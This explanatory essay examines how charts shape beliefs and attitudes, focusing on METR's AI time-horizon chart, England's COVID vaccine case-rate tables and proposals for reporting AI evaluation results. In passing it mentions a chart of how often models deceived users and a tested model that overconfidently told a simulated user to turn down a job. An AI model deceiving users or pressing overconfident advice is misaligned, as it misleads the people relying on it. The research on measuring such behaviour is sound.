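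People who made predictions moved 5.6 points towards the slides' message, and people who didn't moved 4.8, on a scale where the largest possible change was 64. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.45. A study of this size would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. The difference may also understate the value of thinking about the data, because Heyer and colleagues asked both groups to write explanations.

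In *The Impact of Elicitation and Contrasting Narratives*, Rogha, Sah and colleagues expected readers of news articles to change their attitudes more if they first stated their beliefs, but found no significant difference. In a second experiment, they added stories that contrasted with the main chart. Readers were more surprised and interested, but remembered the data less accurately.

Having people predict the data therefore seems to work better for teaching them what a chart shows than for changing their opinions. Heyer and colleagues also promoted only one message, so even a large effect would have meant that people agreed more with the slides, not necessarily that supporters and opponents of needle exchanges ended up closer together.

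### Charts for people who already have an opinion

Charts can persuade some people more than tables do. *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, a 2014 study by Anshul Pandey and colleagues at New York University, presented the same evidence as either charts or tables. The 720 participants read arguments that violent video games don't contribute to youth violence, that lower corporate taxes create jobs, or that imprisonment doesn't reduce crime, according to slides by Fratamico (2014). Among people without a strong opinion, charts were about 8% more persuasive.

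Tables seemed to work better for people who strongly disagreed with the message. *Data Visualization for Human Rights Advocacy*, which Rall wrote with members of the same team, reports that this result was statistically significant on only one of the three topics, but also when the researchers combined all three. There were also fewer strong opponents to study. The finding is tentative, but it fits the preference for raw tables among some members of the anti-mask Facebook groups. If it holds up, a publisher that wants to reach undecided and opposed readers should offer both a chart and a table.

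There is only poor evidence that charts persuade people by making any claim look scientific. An earlier study reported that even a trivial graph made an advertisement more convincing. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated that work four times for *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*. According to Kong and colleagues, the graphs slightly improved understanding and had no effect on persuasion.

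In *When do data visualizations persuade?*, Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023) measured beliefs about particular facts separately from attitudes towards an issue. Their 331 participants looked at six scatterplots of American data on COVID vaccination and six on labour unions. One chart compared states' vaccination rates with their COVID death rates. Before and after seeing each chart, participants drew a line to show how strongly they thought the two quantities were related, and marked how uncertain they were. They also rated their general support for vaccination and union membership at the start and end of each set.

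People revised their beliefs about the relationships, but less when the data conflicted with strong attitudes they held. People's attitudes hardly changed. Someone might accept that states with more vaccinations had fewer deaths and still oppose policies to get people vaccinated.

Participants may have been reasonable to keep their attitudes, because Markant and colleagues deliberately chose some data that seemed to favour each side. For example, states with higher vaccination rates had fewer deaths but more recorded infections. A person who saw both charts had no clear reason to become more or less favourable to vaccination. Comparisons between states are also weak evidence about what vaccines do, because states differ in age, income and testing. The experiment shows that people can learn a fact without changing their attitude, but it does not show that they would ignore stronger evidence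 that all pointed the same way.

### Uncertainty and competing forecasts

Markant and colleagues also varied how much uncertainty the charts showed. One group saw only the best-fitting line through the points, another saw many plausible lines at once, and a third saw the plausible lines one after another in an animation. When the charts showed uncertainty, people with strong attitudes changed their beliefs even less in response to data that conflicted with their views.

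The line alone may have persuaded people by making the data look more certain than it was, so this result isn't necessarily a reason for publishers to leave uncertainty out. Markant and colleagues also cite five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and others in which giving the uncertainty as numbers reduced trust only slightly.

*Imagining Replications* (Hullman, Kay and colleagues, 2017) found that people better remembered the likely spread of an experiment's results when a chart showed separate possible outcomes instead of a continuous curve. Asking people to predict the results of repeated experiments also improved their predictions for new experiments. METR's chart could show 20 plausible trend lines instead of one line with a shaded band, which might help readers see how far the forecasts could diverge.

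Lace Padilla and colleagues ran two online experiments with the CDC's charts of expected COVID deaths. Markant and colleagues report that the number of forecasting models on a chart and the use of cumulative totals both affected how much risk people perceived. Showing more forecasts doesn't necessarily make readers calmer or more cautious. Cumulative charts, whose totals can only go up, made people feel at greater risk, even though the underlying forecasts were the same.

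A chart that extended METR's data with both an exponential and a sigmoid would be more honest than a chart with only one, but it could also let readers pick the curve they already believed in. The COVID experiments don't show whether such a chart would narrow disagreement, because they measured people's sense of risk, not whether people who disagreed moved closer together.

### Showing what other people think

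Publishers could also show readers how their expectations compare with other people's. *Data Through Others' Eyes* (Kim and Reinecke, 2017) found that people remembered data more accurately when they saw that others largely agreed about what to expect. But participants who saw that others shared their mistaken expectation trusted the data less and were more likely to keep their original belief. Showing sceptics METR's results beside other sceptics' guesses might therefore make them doubt the results.

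Charts of public opinion can increase disagreement. Readers tend to move towards the views of the group they identify with, so a poll chart that shows Democrats and Republicans as widely separated red and blue dots can push readers' own opinions further apart. In some cases, such a chart polarises readers more than a sentence reporting the same division. Less partisan designs can avoid some of this effect, but that doesn't mean they narrow existing disagreement.

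This matters for AI because most Democrats and Republicans still want some regulation. A chart emphasising the parties' disagreement over whether the government has done enough could encourage people to treat AI as a partisan issue. A chart of the overall majority would leave out how the parties differ, but would give readers less reason to side with one.

### Warnings about selective data

Sweden appeared often in the pandemic tweets because a chart of one well-chosen country can support almost any conclusion. Lisnic and colleagues later designed features they call guardrails, which expose this kind of cherry-picking on websites where people build their own charts. For example, if a user selects one country, the website can add other countries' lines in the background so that anyone who later sees the chart can tell whether the chosen country is typical.

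In three online experiments, guardrails made people more sceptical of selective charts. They worked best, though not in every case, when the missing data appeared on the same chart. Showing the missing data there is more promising than putting a warning in the accompanying text, because people can share the image without the text. It also doesn't require the reader to trust a fact-checker.

A similar guardrail for METR's chart might be faint lines for other kinds of work, such as operating a computer by sight, where METR found much shorter time horizons than in software. These would discourage readers from treating the software result as a measure of AI in general, but would do little to persuade a reader who accepts all the data and distrusts METR. Guardrails that make people sceptical of a misleading chart also may not help them agree about an accurate one.

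### Expectations about AI models

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much a description can influence people's impressions of an AI system. In the experiment, 162 people in the United States each used one of six language models. Beforehand, they saw a page with a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described a better model than the one they would use, for another third it described a worse one, and for the rest it was accurate.

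Before using their model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at an average of 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among people who expected a worse one. Everyone then used their model to produce an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, both groups moved their ratings towards the models' actual performance, and the gap narrowed but did not close.

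The remaining gap is more striking than it first appears, because accurate judgements would have put the people with unflattering descriptions ahead. Their models were stronger on average than those of the people with flattering descriptions, since nobody can describe the best model as better than it is.

The descriptions didn't affect the quality of what people produced, which depended on the model they were actually using. Morabito and colleagues also found that people's impressions changed according to whether the output met their expectations, and that output quality did not predict the change. The result about quality is uncertain because quality was hard to measure, and noisy scores could easily hide a real connection. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

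The study suggests that two readers of capability charts who expect different things of a model may still disagree after trying it. But participants saw a product page with a few scores, not a chart of progress over time, and the model's name may have influenced them more than the scores did. The study also assigned expectations at random, and people who have argued about AI for years may hold theirs more firmly. It did not ask anyone about policy.

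### How far the evidence goes

The table compares the evidence on each remedy. "Attitudes" includes people's views on policy.

| Remedy | Understanding and memory | Beliefs and attitudes | Gap between opposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the title | Large effect on the message people remember | No clear effect on attitudes | No direct evidence |
| Predicting the data first | Better recall, except of familiar data | Little or no extra change | No direct evidence |
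| Using charts instead of tables | Small improvement at best | More persuasive for undecided people | Tables may work better for opponents |
| Showing uncertainty | Better recall of the possible spread | Less belief change when data conflict with strong attitudes | No direct evidence |
| Showing other people's views | Better recall when others agree | People move towards their own group | Charts by party can widen it |
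| Exposing selective data | More scepticism towards the chart | Little evidence on policy views | No direct evidence |

The results on memory are the most likely to apply to AI, because the effect appeared in two experiments and people probably rely on titles for much the same reasons whether a chart is about refugees or software tasks. Prediction may be less useful for METR's chart. Many people who argue about it have seen it dozens of times, like the participants who already knew about fast food. Newcomers may not know what a time horizon is and would need an explanation as well.

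Findings about attitudes are harder to carry over from one subject to another. Since views on AI are less settled than views on vaccines, charts may influence them more, as they did with the undecided people in Pandey's experiment. But the experiments on axis scales found that a chart changed what people inferred from the data more than what they wanted governments to do. Most participants in this research were also paid for their attention. Kong and colleagues made people look at each chart for at least 30 seconds, because some people in an early trial had looked too briefly to remember anything. Someone scrolling past a chart on social media may see little more than the title.

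To test this directly, researchers could recruit people who want to slow AI development and people who want to speed it up. The researchers would ask participants how long a task today's best systems can complete at 80% success, how they expect that length to change in two years, and which policies they support. Half of each group, chosen at random, would then see METR's usual chart. The other half would see a version with the 80% time horizons, the uncertainty and the results for other kinds of work. Everyone would answer the same questions again immediately afterward and a month later.

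The researchers would then compare how much the gap between the two groups shrank with each chart, separately for facts, forecasts and policies. They would also need to check the answers about facts against METR's data, because a misleading chart could lead both groups to agree on something false. If the new chart brought forecasts closer but left policy views unchanged, the remaining disagreement would probably be about values or about what the policies would achieve.

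Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the better chart narrowed the gap by 0.2 standard deviations more than the usual one, a small effect, but larger than the one Heyer and colleagues found for prediction. The researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level if they compared only the final answers. That is four times as many as they would need to detect an average effect of the same size on everyone, because they have to estimate a change in each group and then the difference between the changes. If people's answers before and after the chart had a correlation of 0.8, using both would reduce the number to about 1,100.

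## What is lost when charts are shared, and what publishers did about it

Participants in a trial like that would study the whole chart, but people on social media often see only a screenshot or a single number. In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. People shared the estimate widely, often without the interval.

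The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom. At METR's original rate, horizons take two years, or about three and a half doublings, to grow that much. The bottom was also well below the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR had recently estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the interval alone couldn't show that Opus 4.5 was the better model.

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly sampling its tasks at random and working out the horizon for each sample. At the time it had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, so a few of them could change the result a lot. In January 2026 METR raised that number to 31 and estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The estimate had risen by 31 minutes, which is small compared with either interval but looks like a mistake to anyone who remembers only the earlier estimate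 of 4 hours 49 minutes.

The same month, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of the chart. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, although comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the horizons. METR's announcement had given the interval in the same sentence as the estimate, and people still left it out. Kwa told MIT Technology Review that the hype around AI would lead people to drop the caveats whatever METR did.

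### What people took the axis to mean

A time horizon describes tasks by how long they take a person. Kwa's note starts with the mistaken belief that it is how long an AI system can work on its own. The mistake is easy to make because the vertical axis is in hours and people often describe agents as working through a day. Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day could mean eight hours of running time or a job that takes a person eight hours.

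The hours on METR's chart are the time a person would need to do the task. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. A weak agent can also run all night and produce nothing useful. Someone who reads the axis as running time will misjudge how fast these systems are and learn little about how hard a task they can handle.

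People also treat the horizon as a measure of how much work they can hand over. Kwa warns that doubling it doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. The horizon also varies greatly with the kind of work, and Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

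Even the 80% horizon, which many critics prefer, can mislead. METR reads it off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. If a model gets better at very long tasks that it usually fails, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one well.

He still stood by the long-run trend of a doubling every six or seven months, and the forecast that horizons would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, in 2030. That forecast now looks slow. If horizons kept growing from 27 hours at the pace METR reported in November 2026, they would pass 167 hours in the second half of 2027.

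### Charts that were wrong

People misread METR's chart even though it was accurate. Other charts have misled readers because they were badly drawn, and those are easier to fix.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a bar chart of scores on a coding benchmark. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, labelled 52.8%, was taller than the bar for the older o3 model, labelled 69.1%. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, although GPT-4o had scored only 30.8%. On another chart, of how often models deceived users, a bar labelled 50.0% was shorter than one labelled 47.4%. Viewers noticed within minutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup" and pointed people to the company's written announcement, which had correct charts and gave the 50.0% deception figure as 16.5%.

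In May 2020 Georgia's health department published a bar chart of COVID cases in the five worst-affected counties. The bars ran from tallest to shortest instead of in date order, with 2 May before 26 April, so cases seemed to be falling steadily. Georgia had begun reopening businesses about two weeks earlier, and critics suspected the state had arranged the chart to justify the reopening. A spokeswoman for the governor said the department had sorted the bars to make the peaks easier to see. She apologised, and the department put the dates in order.

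Both organisations could fix the problem by replacing the chart, because people could agree that 52.8 is less than 69.1, or that April comes before May, whatever they thought about AI or lockdowns. Neither side had a reason to defend the faulty version. The organisations apologised, but they couldn't withdraw the screenshots people had already shared, and the Georgia chart gave people a lasting reason to distrust the state's figures. When people draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate chart, the publisher has no error to correct.

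### England's vaccine tables

The UK Health Security Agency had this problem in autumn 2021, when it published weekly reports on COVID vaccination in England. Tables and a bar chart in its *COVID-19 vaccine surveillance report week 42* (2021) showed a higher case rate among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people in every age group from 30 upwards. Among people in their forties, there were 1,731 cases per 100,000 people with two doses and 773 per 100,000 with none. People used such figures to argue that the vaccines didn't work, but the same report showed that unvaccinated people in their forties were about four times as likely to go into hospital with COVID.

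To calculate a case rate, the agency had to divide the number of cases by the number of people. It had a good count of vaccinated people because the health service recorded every dose. It had no such count of unvaccinated people, so it subtracted the vaccinated from an estimate of the whole population:

unvaccinated people = total population − vaccinated people

Any error in the total therefore ends up entirely in the unvaccinated group, which is much smaller. Suppose a town has vaccinated 9,500 people and 95 of them catch COVID in a month, along with four unvaccinated people. The town has two estimates of its population.

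| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Vaccinated | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Unvaccinated | 500 | 200 |
| Cases per 100,000 vaccinated people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases per 100,000 unvaccinated people | 800 | 2,000 |

The population estimates differ by only 3%. But unvaccinated people seem to catch COVID less often than vaccinated people with the higher estimate, and twice as often with the lower one.

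England also had two population estimates. The agency used a register of National Health Service patients, which still included some people who had moved abroad. The alternative came from the Office for National Statistics, which updates census figures each year. In *Communicating data is more than just presenting the numbers*, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, calculated the case rates both ways. For people in their seventies, the register's total was 4% higher than the census-based one, but it made the unvaccinated group 363% larger. The agency had recorded 794 cases in four weeks among unvaccinated people of that age, a group of roughly 255,000 according to the register or 55,000 according to the census-based estimate.

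| Age | Cases per 100,000 with two doses | Unvaccinated, using the register | Unvaccinated, using the census-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 546 | 671 | 1,090 |
| 40–49 | 1,945 | 834 | 2,207 |
| 70–79 | 636 | 312 | 1,444 |
| 80 and over | 434 | 334 | 312 |

With the census-based estimate, unvaccinated people had the higher rate in every age group under 80. But that estimate was also flawed, because in some older age groups it was smaller than the number of people who had received a vaccine.

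Even with a perfect population count, the table couldn't have shown how well the vaccines worked. The agency could count only people who came forward for a test, and vaccinated people were probably more willing to do so and may also have mixed with others more. Unvaccinated people were more likely to have had COVID recently, which gave them some immunity. To estimate how well the vaccines worked, the agency compared the vaccination status of people who tested positive with that of people who tested negative, adjusting for age, place and other differences. Studies of this and other kinds estimated that two doses gave 65% to 95% protection against illness with symptoms and over 90% against hospital admission.

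### What the regulator changed

The regulator met the UK Health Security Agency on 28 October 2021 to discuss the risk that the tables would mislead people. The agency published a revised report, *COVID-19 vaccine surveillance report week 43*, the same day. In the previous week's report it had called the comparison "not the most appropriate method" for judging vaccines. Now it stated in bold type that nobody should use the raw data to estimate how well vaccines work, and explained why. It also removed the bar charts of rates, moved the rates into a separate table and put the word "unadjusted" at the top of every column.

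Removing the charts and relabelling the columns were probably the most useful changes for people who saw only a screenshot. People who copy a table usually include its column headings but can easily leave out a warning from another page.

The regulator's director general, Ed Humpherson, wrote to the agency's chief executive on 1 November that there was "considerable room for further improvement". In the letter, published by the Office for Statistics Regulation as *COVID-19 vaccine surveillance statistics*, he said that people could still use the rates to argue that vaccines were ineffective. He suggested that the agency show the rates calculated from both population sources and mark the column for unvaccinated people as a particular concern. For people in their seventies, readers would then have seen an unvaccinated rate of either 312 or 1,444, against 636 for vaccinated people, which would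 have made it hard to miss that the data didn't settle which group had the higher case rate.

The UK Health Security Agency defended the register the next day in a blog post, *Transparency and data* (2021). The register is a list of named people, so the agency could match each case to a vaccination record, which it couldn't do with a population estimate. The agency accepted that the rates for younger unvaccinated people might look too low, but said the figures helped hospitals plan. It also argued that openness with explanation was the best answer to misinformation. Humpherson had already written that openness and consistency "should not be at the expense of informing the public appropriately".

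The changes don't seem to have stopped the misuse, though neither the letter nor the blog post includes counts of misleading posts before and after. The UK Health Security Agency's *COVID-19 vaccine surveillance report week 44* (2021) still presented cases by vaccination status, with the same warning. Later in November the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed a similar publication, on deaths by vaccination status. It found the added explanations helpful but wrote that "controversy remains". In February 2022 Public Health Scotland stopped publishing its own weekly figures by vaccination status because people kept misrepresenting them.

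The anti-mask Facebook groups treated missing data as proof that officials had something to hide, so a health department that withdraws an awkward table gives such groups another example. Publishing both rates would have kept the data public and made a confident false claim harder to support.

### METR's corrections and guidance

METR has made similar changes without a regulator. The page with its chart now answers common questions, starting with whether a time horizon is how long an agent can act by itself. METR also explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them separately.

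METR also warns on the page against treating the chart as a complete record of the best models. In September 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. A few months without a new high point may therefore reflect METR's workload more than a slowdown in AI.

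METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, in the same update as the result for Claude Mythos. People who visited the page to see the record figure also saw that the tasks could barely measure it. The UK agency strengthened its warning only after people had misused the tables.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation behind its published estimates. Regularisation is a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, announced in February, to about 12. Both figures lie well inside the model's confidence interval, so the correction changed little for readers who had paid attention to the interval. METR recorded it in a public log of updates, but the one-line entry doesn't give the old and new values, so anyone who had shared the February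 figure would have had to look up the difference.

METR also publishes its data and analysis code, which has probably done more for the debate than the list of questions. ErnestScribbler's robustness check and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of task difficulty both relied on this data and code. Critics and defenders of the chart can now check many of each other's claims instead of arguing over whom to trust. The UK regulator likewise used public figures to recalculate the agency's case rates. But most people who see a number on social media are not prepared to do this kind of analysis, so open data helps them less.

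### Proposals for reporting AI results

Several research groups want everyone who publishes AI results to supply this kind of context. The most detailed proposal comes from Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, who reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and built a website that collects published results in a standard form. Their checklist asks evaluators to give examples of valid and invalid interpretations, to record disputes over what a result means, and to provide a way of correcting errors after publication. An entry for Opus 4.5 in January 2026 might have looked like this:

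| Item on the checklist | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 5 hours 20 minutes at 50% success, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Valid interpretation | The model can complete much longer software tasks than the leading models of 2023 |
| Invalid interpretation | The model can work alone for five hours, or can do any office job that takes five hours |
| Dispute | Critics doubt that tidy, automatically scored tasks represent real work |
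| Correction | METR first published 4 hours 49 minutes, then revised the figure after enlarging its set of tasks |

The card's record of disputes is its most promising item for readers who disagree. A sceptic who finds the main objection beside the result has less reason to suspect the publisher of hiding it, and an enthusiast can't share the whole card without sharing the objection.

The website covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several had, the scores could differ widely. GPT-5's score on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported it. Two people could therefore cite different scores for the same model, each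 from a real source.

The website has a technical view and a plain-language summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations, whom they found through their own contacts. The feedback was generally positive, and one policy specialist said the cards saved a great deal of time. The interviews don't show that the cards help people understand results better, and the researchers still plan a systematic study of how people use the site. They also worry that developers will present a fully completed card as evidence of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the evaluation is well documented.

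ImpactBench, released in October 2026, instead lets readers trace a simple summary back to the evidence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 48,540 simulated conversations to test how ten AI models treat the people who talk to them. It presents the results as an "AI nutrition label", modelled on food labels. Readers can go from a model's overall score to its scores in areas such as learning or physical health, then to a single behaviour and the conversations themselves.

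The layers matter because an overall score can hide important details. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth out of ten for helpful behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. Another model told a simulated user to turn down a job, then said it had been too certain and went back to discussing the options. Someone who read only the end of that conversation would not have understood why the model failed the test.

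Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to check a sample of the conversations. In 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, most experts agreed with the AI model's scores. This agreement supports the scores behind the label but doesn't show whether a parent or teacher would read the label correctly. People who share the results may also copy only the top layer, as they copied METR's estimate without its interval.

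*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators should state what they think a score measures. Suppose two models each answer eight out of ten questions correctly. If capability means the average score, they are equal. But if some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others, the model that got those questions right should rank higher. Jo and Wilson applied several such theories of capability to the same benchmark results and reached systematically different interpretations. They say readers need to know which theory the evaluator used, but they don't claim that one is always best. They did not test how readers interpret the results.

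METR already meets much of this demand, but people still misread the axis. Stating a theory is more useful to researchers such as Nguyen and Fithian, who can replace one of its assumptions and see what changes.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for AI systems in high-stakes work, also asks developers to set a minimum score for each part of a task before they see any scores, to keep them from choosing a standard that suits the result. The researchers didn't do this in their own trial, and they say so on the card. Their system averaged 0.92, but it would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two parts, comparing methods and describing limitations. The card also places the reliability measure next to the researchers' interpretation of it, so that readers can accept the number and still reject the conclusion.

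For a chart that spreads mainly through social media, the wording of the result may matter more than any card. When people read "Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes", they may imagine an agent running for that long. METR could instead write that the model "succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a newcomer roughly two to twenty hours". That wording is longer, but it includes the success rate, the kind of work and whose time is measured. It also gives the hours only as a range, so anyone who copies them copies the uncertainty too.
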